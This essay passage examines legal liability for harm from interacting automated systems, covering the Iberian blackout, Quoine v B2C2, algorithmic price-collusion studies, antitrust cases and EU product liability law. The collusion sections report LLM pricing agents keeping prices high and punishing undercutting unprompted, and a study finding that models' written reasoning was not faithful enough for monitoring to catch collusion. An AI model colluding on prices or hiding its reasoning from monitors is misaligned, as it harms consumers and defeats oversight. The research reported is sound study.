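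Spain also let its 400-kilovolt network run at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of continental Europe used a limit of 420. A higher limit gives an operator more freedom on ordinary days but leaves a smaller margin below the voltage at which power plants start to disconnect.

Some people blamed renewable energy. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that the blackout had raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, criticism that the left-wing government rejected. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. This distinction is sound but a little too simple, because solar plants can control voltage if they have suitable equipment and rules require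 them to use it, and most of Spain's were not doing so that day.

Like the air-accident investigators, the panel aimed to find causes and prevent a repeat. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes its purpose as technical analysis, transparency and learning, and its published conclusions do not name any company as having broken a rule. The panel was less independent than the BFU, because an association of grid operators organised the inquiry and some people blamed a grid operator for the blackout. The panel's two chairs came from operators that the blackout had not affected, which reduced this problem but did not remove it.

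### The operator, the generators and the government

The companies had begun blaming each other long before the panel finished. In June 2025 the Spanish government presented its own inquiry, which criticised both sides. It found that Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's grid, had scheduled too few conventional plants to control voltage and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before the blackout. Some of the scheduled plants had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, although they were paid for the service. Other plants had disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to.

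Red Eléctrica replied the next day that its planning had been correct, and that the blackout would not have happened if conventional plants had controlled voltage as the rules required. Aelec, the association of large electricity companies, answered that its members had complied and that keeping the voltage stable was the operator's job.

Red Eléctrica's statement is a but-for claim, and it could be true without clearing the company. Perhaps better performance by the plants on duty would have prevented the blackout, and perhaps one more plant would have too. If both are true, each side caused the blackout in the ordinary legal sense. The government's position was also awkward, because the state sets the framework for voltage control and owns a fifth of Red Eléctrica's parent company, so the government was unlikely to examine its own part most closely in an inquiry.

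To show that a plant broke a rule, a regulator or claimant would have to establish the voltage at which it disconnected, how long it had waited, and where the voltage was measured. The place of measurement can decide the case because a transformer usually sits between the plant and the grid, and the voltage can be too high on the plant's side while it is within limits on the grid's side. The plant's owner would then have protected its equipment against a real danger that the grid operator's instruments did not detect.

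It is still easier to prove that a plant disconnected too early than to find fault when every plant kept to its permitted setting. In the four-plant example, no owner broke a rule. ICAO could resolve the conflict between TCAS and controllers by ranking one instruction above the other, but the plants' settings do not contradict each other, so a ranking would not help. Someone has to collect the settings and simulate what happens when the first plant disconnects. The grid operator is the obvious choice, provided that the rules require plant owners to disclose their settings and let the operator demand changes. If the operator then skipped the simulation or ignored its result, a court would have a specific breach to examine.

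## Intent, knowledge and agreement when programs deal with programs

A grid operator that skips a required simulation is in breach regardless of what its engineers knew or intended. Other wrongs depend on what somebody knew, intended or agreed to. Cancelling an order is lawful, and Sarao's cancellations were a crime only because he planned them when he placed the orders. A court may release a buyer from a mistaken bargain if the seller knew about the mistake. Rivals who charge the same high price usually break the law only if they agreed to charge it. When two programs deal with each other, judges have to look for that knowledge, intent or agreement in the people who built or ran them.

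### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on knowledge is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, making about 98 percent of the market-making trades. It made them with a program that used prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, staff changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it stopped receiving outside prices and stopped placing orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. Someone had also disabled the alert for this fault.

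Over the next six days, trading used up most of the remaining orders. By the night of 19 April, the few left were at extreme prices. The exchange's software used those prices to value the debts of two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because the valuation indicated that they might be unable to repay, the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

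That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether so that it would keep running even if there were no orders to copy. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoins at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoins. The exchange sold 3,000 bitcoins on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5 bitcoins.

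Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in the exchange's terms that made a filled order irreversible. A month before the trades, Quoine had posted on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this notice gave it no contractual right to do so.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine also argued that the trades were not binding because its two customers had made them by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known and behaved unconscionably.

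Four of the five judges ruled that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. They held that the programs' trades were valid contracts, even though no human knew about them at the time, because the programs' owners had chosen to deal in this way. They also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. Pulsar and Tomita had been wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, but its reliability was not a term of their trades with B2C2.

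The majority then considered what B2C2 would have had to know if there had been such a mistake. B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked at what the person who had determined those outputs knew. The trial judge had considered only Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the code. The majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of each trade, and what anyone running the program knew. A firm that discovers an error after launch and leaves its program running to profit from it therefore can't rely on the programmer's earlier ignorance.

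The test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to exploit this. The judges found that Boonen, the programmer, was not acting to exploit such a mistake. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He had thought a trade at that price unlikely, and he learned of the exchange's failure only afterwards. To know of the mistake in advance, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

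Awkwardly, this rule makes a programmer who thinks carefully about when someone might accept an absurd price more likely to acquire guilty knowledge than one who never considers it. The judges treated wilful blindness as knowledge, but it helped Boonen that he had not thought in any detail about who would pay 10 bitcoins for an ether.

### What a reasonable trader would have seen

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority had left out the circumstances that normally reveal a mistake. A human trader who saw those prices that night would have realised at once that something had broken. Mance would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have concluded from the actual events, even if no human was watching. B2C2 in effect answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when it sent Quoine a message headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the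 message little weight because it came after the trades.

Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords." He would have let the court set the trades aside unless doing so would harm an innocent third party, such as someone who had since bought the bitcoins from B2C2. He did not treat Quoine's carelessness as decisive, because the same failure could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

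On these facts the dissent seems more persuasive, because everyone who saw the prices recognised an error and nobody had yet relied on the trades. Its test would be harder to apply to a price 30 percent from normal in a crash, when a reasonable trader may not be able to tell an error from a panic. An exchange can avoid this problem by publishing its cancellation thresholds in advance, as US stock exchanges did after the flash crash. One merit of the majority's decision is that Quoine, whose own oversight had started the problem, owed B2C2 the proceeds.

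The majority's rule covers deterministic programs. A language model can respond differently to the same input, and its developer may never have considered the transaction in dispute, so the knowledge of the firm running it will probably matter more. If a company sees from its logs that its purchasing agent is profiting from suppliers' typing errors and leaves it running, the majority's reasoning about later knowledge seems to apply.

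### How programs learn to punish undercutting

Price-fixing law is harder to apply to programs because a claimant has to show an agreement between at least two firms. Economists use the term *algorithmic collusion* when pricing programs reach prices above the competitive level, whether or not their owners have an agreement.

Many of the experiments use the same simulated market, in which two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In the competitive benchmark, where each firm chooses its best price given the other's, each charges about $1.47 and earns $22.29 per period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 per period from each.

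Each firm can gain briefly by undercutting that higher price. If it drops to $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.92, it earns $41.17 for one period instead of $33.75. But if the rival responds by charging $1.47 from then on, the firm's profit soon falls back to $22.29. It gains $7.42 once and loses $11.46 in every later period. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar earned next period. Undercutting does not pay if *d* is at least (41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.29), or about 0.39. A reasonably patient seller that expects this punishment therefore keeps its price high.

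In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed that pricing programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. They tried prices at random at first and gradually settled on those that had earned the most. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of periods, their profits were typically 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both returned to high prices over several periods.

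These results depend heavily on the set-up. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that their stability varies with the timing of price changes and with what each seller can observe. A shop is also unlikely to let a program experiment with its prices for that long.

### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in the same simulated market. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or tell it that its rival was a program.

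The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated the importance of profit, while the other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were substantially higher with the first version, and profits came close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without intending to affect competition.

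The agents' notes suggested why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and her colleagues went back to early periods of each run and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and then gradually raise them again, much as the Q-learning programs had. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

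A prosecutor might look for evidence of intent in what a model writes before choosing a price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's written reasoning accurately reflected its cooperative intent but not the structure of its reasoning. The model whose written reasoning was most faithful in structure also charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning alone is not enough to prevent collusion. Even an accurate note about avoiding a price war would not prove that a rival had agreed to anything, because it would show only what one firm's program had produced.

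### Whether collusion survives real markets

Most of these experiments match a program against a copy of itself, whereas real competitors differ in their software, data and planning periods. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or short-sighted by instructing them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

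| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% or 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

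The results partly support the sceptics. Collusion largely disappeared with five sellers or incompatible programs, but a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Three sellers had a larger markup than two, though they took longer to reach it. Fish and her colleagues also tested some differences between sellers and found that high prices persisted, so the disagreement is partly about which differences are typical of real markets.

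Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a firm connects a model to the market can matter more than whether it uses one. They used a harsher market, in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Two agents kept prices high when each received the full price history, including its rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Two agents soon pushed prices close to cost when each instead received a summary of its own results every 25 periods and returned the probability of choosing each possible price.

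To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market with similar products. Prices stayed high when they changed only the form of the model's answer. Prices fell most when they hid the rival's prices or summarised the history. They repeated each variation only five times, and runs varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

One of their single runs shows that sellers can reach high prices together with little in common. A language model competed with a simple program that raised its price one step after any sale and lowered it one step after selling nothing. Nobody had designed the program to cooperate or punish. From the third period, the model matched the program's price exactly. Customers split between them, so the program made a sale every period and kept raising its price. Both reached the maximum allowed price in period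 21 and stayed there.

Field evidence is much scarcer. The best-known study, by Stephanie Assad and co-authors, covers German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. The researchers could not see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in pricing patterns, such as more frequent price changes. According to a summary by Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software. In an early version of the study, margins in markets with two stations rose by about 28 percent when both adopted it.

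Better demand forecasting could also raise margins, but then margins should have risen at stations with no local rival, and they did not. The increase in two-station markets also took about a year to appear, which is consistent with gradual learning. But the researchers did not see the software, so they could not determine whether the two stations ran separate programs that had learned to avoid undercutting or got prices from the same supplier, a difference that matters a great deal in law.

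### When shared software supplies an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms that watch each other's prices and separately decide not to undercut have not conspired, even if their customers pay as much as they would under a cartel. An agreement between people to fix prices is still illegal if they later automate it with software. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in 2015 to fixing prices with rivals and writing code to carry out the deal.

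Rivals can also reach an agreement without speaking to each other. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in its 2016 *Eturas* ruling. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had messaged the travel agencies using it about a 3 percent cap on online discounts, and had changed the software to make larger discounts harder to give. The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have joined in the cap. The agency could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the cap to the authorities or regularly giving bigger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that anyone had read it. A court might have to decide whether a company "knew" about a message that only its AI agent had opened.

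US courts have been more hesitant to infer an agreement from a shared tool. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that used the same company's software to recommend room prices. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), the guests first alleged that the hotels had conspired to follow the recommendations, and then that the hotels' separate licences with the supplier had together restrained trade. A Nevada court dismissed both claims, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the dismissal in August 2025. Baker McKenzie's *United States Ninth Circuit on Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) says the court held that competitors do not break the law merely by each adopting similar pricing tools.

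The judges decided only whether the licences restrained trade, because the guests had dropped their claim of a conspiracy among the hotels by the time of the appeal (Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*). Joshua Davis, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs, worried that the decision might still encourage anticompetitive behaviour (Berger Montague's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Bolsters Legality of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025)). In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case.

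The cases against RealPage had a stronger basis because landlords gave the company non-public information about their rents, and its software used the pooled data to recommend rents to them and their competitors. The US Justice Department sued in 2024 and settled in November 2025. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that RealPage can no longer use real-time, detailed pricing data but can still train its models on non-public data at least a year old. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed in 2025 to pay over $141 million. Because these cases settled, they did not establish how much data-sharing is enough to prove an agreement.

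Keppo and colleagues gave one seller less data than the other, and they see their results as support for the theory behind the government's case. Their setup only loosely matches the settlement, which restricts the data behind everyone's recommendations. Bichler and colleagues' experiments with hidden prices are closer to the settlement, and they too suggest that less information about rivals can mean lower prices.

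In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned that companies could face criminal charges if they knowingly used an algorithm to do what they could not lawfully agree to do directly (DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026)). Glad's test depends on human decisions, not on who wrote the code, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability*. Prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors had agreed, as Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* notes. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Signals Criminal Risk for AI Powered Pricing Tools* adds that the courts have not tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, since the Topkins case ended in a plea. The department also considered criminal charges over apartment rents but brought a civil case instead.

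### California's AB 325 and New York's rent law

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans anyone who uses or distributes such an algorithm from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommendations. The definition covers any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence a price (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). The data can be public (Alston & Bird, 2025).

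California's AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under the state's antitrust law, because a plausible allegation of conspiracy is enough. In federal court, a claimant generally has to allege facts that exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025). California's lower requirement could help a claimant obtain a firm's logs and instructions before the case is dismissed for lack of evidence, but the claimant still has to prove the conspiracy.

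Lawmakers had considered a much broader ban. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one draft would have prohibited using a common pricing algorithm if the user knew or should have known certain facts about it, even if there was no agreement. Morgan Lewis reports that the legislature also dropped a plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data.

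The law as passed leaves independent programs largely alone. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an explanation that businesses using their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". Two shops that rent the same language model might fall within the definition, since both would be using the same software with competitor data. But neither would have broken either ban unless they had conspired or one had coerced the other. The two GPT-4 agents in Fish and her colleagues' experiment could therefore have raised prices in California without their owners breaking this law. AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but it does not make up for the lack of an agreement.

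New York has gone further for housing by banning the use of algorithms to set residential rents. The ban took effect on 15 December 2025, and Multifamily Dive (2026) calls it the first such state ban. RealPage had already sued, arguing that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech by restricting lawful advice and analysis, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). The state's attorney general replied that such algorithms let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow. A federal court has since blocked part of the law, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026). The free-speech argument is easier to make for software that advises a landlord than for a program that changes prices without human approval.

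### Whether to prohibit the high price itself

A legislature could close the gap by making firms liable for collusive prices whether or not they agreed. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers however the programs arrive at them, and that only outcomes are currently practical to measure. If companies can replace a secret meeting with two profit-seeking agents and get the same prices, a law that requires proof of an agreement will catch fewer and fewer of them.

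The traditional objection comes from the legal scholar Donald Turner, who argued in 1962 that a court could not sensibly order firms to stop taking their rivals' likely reactions into account, since any business in a small market has to do that. But a court can order changes to a program. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing algorithms that support collusive prices, and having investigators examine the code or test how a program responds to a rival's prices. A firm would then be liable for using a program that punishes price cuts, even without an agreement and regardless of the price it charged.

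Such a test would be difficult to design. A program that matches a rival's discount may be punishing the rival or competing for customers, and buyers benefit from competition. Hiding rivals' prices from programs would avoid that problem, but it might also prevent a shop from noticing that it had become too expensive. If the law banned high prices directly, a court would have to estimate the competitive price, which researchers know in an experiment because they chose the costs and the demand. The court could mistake high prices caused by a shortage or a better product for collusion.

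An outcome-based law may also be unfair, because a seller's price depends partly on the other seller's program. Bichler and colleagues' language model reached the maximum price against one simple rule, but against a faster learning program it eventually stopped charging a high price. A shop could therefore start breaking the law without changing anything, because a competitor had replaced its software.

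Banning the outcome alone therefore seems too blunt, but requiring proof of an agreement lets firms ignore what their own programs are doing. The Singapore majority's treatment of later knowledge suggests a compromise. A regulator that found persistently high prices could notify each seller and require it to test its program against simulated price cuts. A seller would not be liable for starting with a program that happened to combine badly with others, but it would be liable if the tests showed that its program punished price cuts and the seller kept using it unchanged.

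## Dividing the loss among many contributors

A court that has found several firms liable still has to decide how much each pays, and who bears the loss if one cannot pay. Insolvency will be a common problem with AI agents because a company with almost no assets can launch one.

Suppose three firms' programs together cause a loss of $100 million. The court attributes 60 percent of it to firm A, 30 percent to firm B and 10 percent to firm C, by comparing the firms' fault or by using a measure such as the Shapley value. B is insolvent and pays nothing.

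### Who covers the insolvent firm

Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $100 million from either solvent firm, which must then recover the others' shares itself. If A pays, it gets $10 million back from C and nothing from B. If C pays, it gets $60 million back from A and bears the remaining $40 million, four times its own share. C also has to raise the full $100 million before A reimburses it.

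Under *several liability*, A owes $60 million and C owes $10 million. The victim recovers $70 million and bears B's share.

Some legal systems *reallocate* the insolvent firm's share among the solvent firms in proportion to their own shares. A then bears 60/70 of the loss and C bears 10/70. The victim recovers her full loss, and it no longer matters which firm she sues first.

| Rule ($ million) | Victim recovers | A bears | C bears |
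|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, victim collects from A | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Joint and several, victim collects from C | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Several | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Reallocation | 100 | 85.7 | 14.3 |

Many US states mix these rules. In Texas, for example, a defendant is generally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. Under that rule, A would owe $100 million and C would owe at most $10 million.

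In a market, the victim may also be one of the contributors. Suppose C itself suffered the $100 million loss and was 10 percent responsible for it. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a 1977 American model law, divides an insolvent party's share among everyone at fault, including the claimant. C would collect about $85.7 million from A and bear the rest. Crypto exchanges go further when they cover a shortfall from winning customers' profits, since those customers may have contributed nothing to the shortfall.

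### What each rule does to incentives

Joint liability gives firms a reason to choose their partners carefully. If firm A might have to pay firm B's share, it will want to know whether B is insured before connecting its agent to B's. This works in a supply chain or among the members of an exchange. On the open internet, A can't choose which agents its own will meet, so joint liability mostly makes it expensive for wealthy firms to take part.

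Several liability spares A that risk, but it gives companies a reason to put their most dangerous agents in subsidiaries with few assets, leaving the victims with the loss. Companies can do the same under joint liability, but then the other firms pay for the loss, and they are better placed than the victims to insist that everyone carries insurance.

Dividing a loss also weakens each contributor's reason to prevent it. Suppose the $100 million loss has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, and C could halve that chance with an order limit that costs it $2 million a year. The limit would cut the expected annual loss from $10 million to $5 million, which is well worth the cost. But if C is strictly liable for 10 percent of the loss, the limit saves it only $500,000 a year, so C won't adopt it. With reallocation C would save about $700,000, which is still too little. A, with 60 percent,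 would save $3 million from a similar limit and would adopt it.

A negligence rule can avoid this problem. If A and B have taken reasonable care and C alone has not, C is the only liable firm and faces the whole loss, an expected $10 million a year. It will spend $2 million to avoid that. But this works only if a court can name the precaution C should have taken, and often nobody can when harm emerges from an interaction.

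### When nobody can prove whose act caused the harm

The court in this example knew each contributor's share. Judges have also faced cases where the claimant could not prove which defendant caused the injury.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had used the same kind of shot and were equally likely to have fired the pellet, so Summers could not show that either had probably done it. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, requiring each hunter to show that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

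That solution is fair enough when there are two careless defendants and one of them certainly caused the harm, but it looks much less fair when there are 200. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court heard the claim of Judith Sindell, who blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which had supplied her mother. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share, unless it could prove that her mother had not taken its product. The court later confirmed that this liability was several, so a claimant who sues companies with 70 percent of the market recovers 70 percent of her loss.

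*Market-share liability* works by averaging. A company that sold a tenth of the DES probably caused about a tenth of the injuries, so by paying a tenth of every claim it pays roughly what it would owe if each injury could be traced to its source. Errors in individual claims even out over thousands of similar cases, but a single market crash is only one case. The method also needs products that are equally dangerous, and US courts have mostly refused to use it for asbestos, which came in many forms. Agents with different instructions and permissions differ at least as much. The method would be better suited to a thousand copies of one agent with the same settings.

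English judges reached a similar position in asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after several employers had each exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not show which exposure had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that an employer was liable if its breach of duty had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it added that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma by making the employers jointly and severally liable. If the shares in the $100 million example were shares of risk, the victim would recover $70 million under *Barker* and $100 million under Parliament's rule.

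The judges limited *Fairchild* to cases where the possible causes work in the same way or nearly so. In 1988 the House of Lords had refused to presume that a hospital's error with oxygen caused a premature baby to lose his sight, because the error was only one of five possible causes. A market crash in which one program sold, another withdrew its bids and a price feed fell behind seems closer to the baby's case than to the asbestos cases.

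Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI needs only targeted refinements to existing law, because courts already handle similar uncertainty in medical malpractice cases where nobody knows whether better treatment would have saved the patient. In those cases, some courts award compensation for the lost chance of recovery.

Replays of an incident could supply the necessary figures. Suppose, as before, that the harm recurs in 60 of 100 replays with the original agent and in 20 of 100 with a more cautious one. If the cautious agent never causes harm that the original would have avoided, it would have prevented the harm in 40 of the 60 harmful runs, so there is a two-thirds chance that it would have prevented the real harm. A court that requires only that causation be more likely than not would award the victim full damages, while one that compensates for lost chances would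 award two-thirds. The comparison with medicine works well for one agent and one victim. With 50 agents, investigators would have to replay many combinations, and the individual probabilities need not add up to one.

### When every contributor acted lawfully

The judges in these cases relaxed the rules of proof because wrongdoers would otherwise have escaped liability just because there was more than one of them. Both hunters had been careless, and the employers had breached their duties. Sindell alleged that the drug companies had sold an unsafe drug without adequate testing or warnings.

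Emergent harm often poses the reverse problem. In the hypothetical market of five sellers, the victims can prove causation, at least under the NESS test, but cannot show that any seller acted wrongfully, so a presumption about causation will not help them.

*Barker* is the closest precedent, because one of the worker's exposures occurred while he was self-employed. An employer can therefore be liable even when the other sources of risk involved no wrongdoing by anyone else. But each defendant must still have breached a duty, and under *Barker* the victim bears the share of the loss attributed to sources that involved no breach. If only one of ten equal contributors breached a duty, that contributor pays a tenth of the loss.

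Market share and added risk do not justify making lawful contributors pay, but they may still be good ways to measure contributions once a legislature has decided that those contributors should pay.

### The expert group's technological units

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), an expert group advising the European Commission tried to help victims of harm involving several connected systems. In its example, a burglar alarm fails to call the police. The alarm, the smart-home system it was connected to, and the platform on which that system ran were each made by a different company, and the householder cannot tell which part failed.

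The group proposed treating such companies as a "commercial and technological unit" if they cooperate under a contract or a similar arrangement. The victim would have to show that some part of the unit had caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which part. All the companies would then be jointly and severally liable. To decide whether they form a unit, a court would consider whether they market their products together, how far the products depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

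The group also applied the idea to claims between the companies. Suppose A has paid the victim $100 million, B and C form a unit with a combined share of 40 percent, and B is insolvent. A could recover the full $40 million from C. B's share would then fall on C, which chose to do business with B, and that seems fairer than leaving it with A.

A unit could well include the suppliers of an agent's model, harness and tools if they sell these as a package. It would not include the two booksellers, who had no contract with each other. Members of the same exchange have each agreed to its rules, but they don't offer a joint product, so they probably wouldn't be a unit either.

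### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. A claimant would have had to show that a developer or deployer had breached a duty of care and that the AI system's output had caused the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it did. This presumption would have helped claimants who could not see inside a model, but it would have helped less when many agents interacted, because the victim would still have had to prove that a particular agent's output caused the damage.

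The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook. That reply is weak on compensation, because the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI and does not give victims a right to damages.

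The debate also concerns agents that cause harm before anyone sells them. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible during testing. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. EU product liability law may miss such cases, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

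### The new EU product liability rules

The European Union did pass *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces its product liability rules from 1985. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they took every care. The original text applied the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and the old rules to those placed on it before that date, so products launched that day fell under neither. In May 2026 the European Union corrected the text so that the new rules cover products launched on or after 9 December.

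Software counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

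A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This rule comes unusually close to addressing emergent harm. Suppose a smart heater turns itself up whenever the room cools, and another company's program opens the windows whenever the room gets warm. On a winter night, each keeps triggering the other until the heater overheats and starts a fire. Both work as designed, but the heater's maker should have expected that people might own automatic windows.

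The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the product's harmful behaviour. This removes the excuse that Matthias allowed the maker of the self-adjusting lift. The executive who missed a meeting would still receive no compensation, because a missed meeting is not a kind of damage the directive covers.

### Proof, shared liability and other people's acts

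The family whose house burned down would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If they make a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. According to the preamble, a missing log counts as breaking such a rule if the law requires the product to keep one. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to keep the records that investigators need.

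Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link need only show that it is likely. The family would not have to explain how the heater's AI works. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

If both the heater and the window program are defective, the family can collect the whole loss from either maker. National law then determines how the makers divide it, including who covers the share of a maker that is insolvent. A small software company can agree in advance with a manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from it, but the victim can still claim against the software company.

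If only the heater is defective, its maker probably still has to pay for the whole loss. Another party's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability, although fault by the family can. Firm C could therefore have a causal share of 10 percent and owe the whole loss because it alone sold a defective product. This protects victims well, but the outcome depends heavily on how a court applies the test for a defect.

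Manufacturers facing a claim over an interaction are likely to rely on the *development risk defence*. They escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. A company may argue that no test could have included every other company's agent, though its own ignorance is not a defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. The same interaction could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

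### Lost money and late laws

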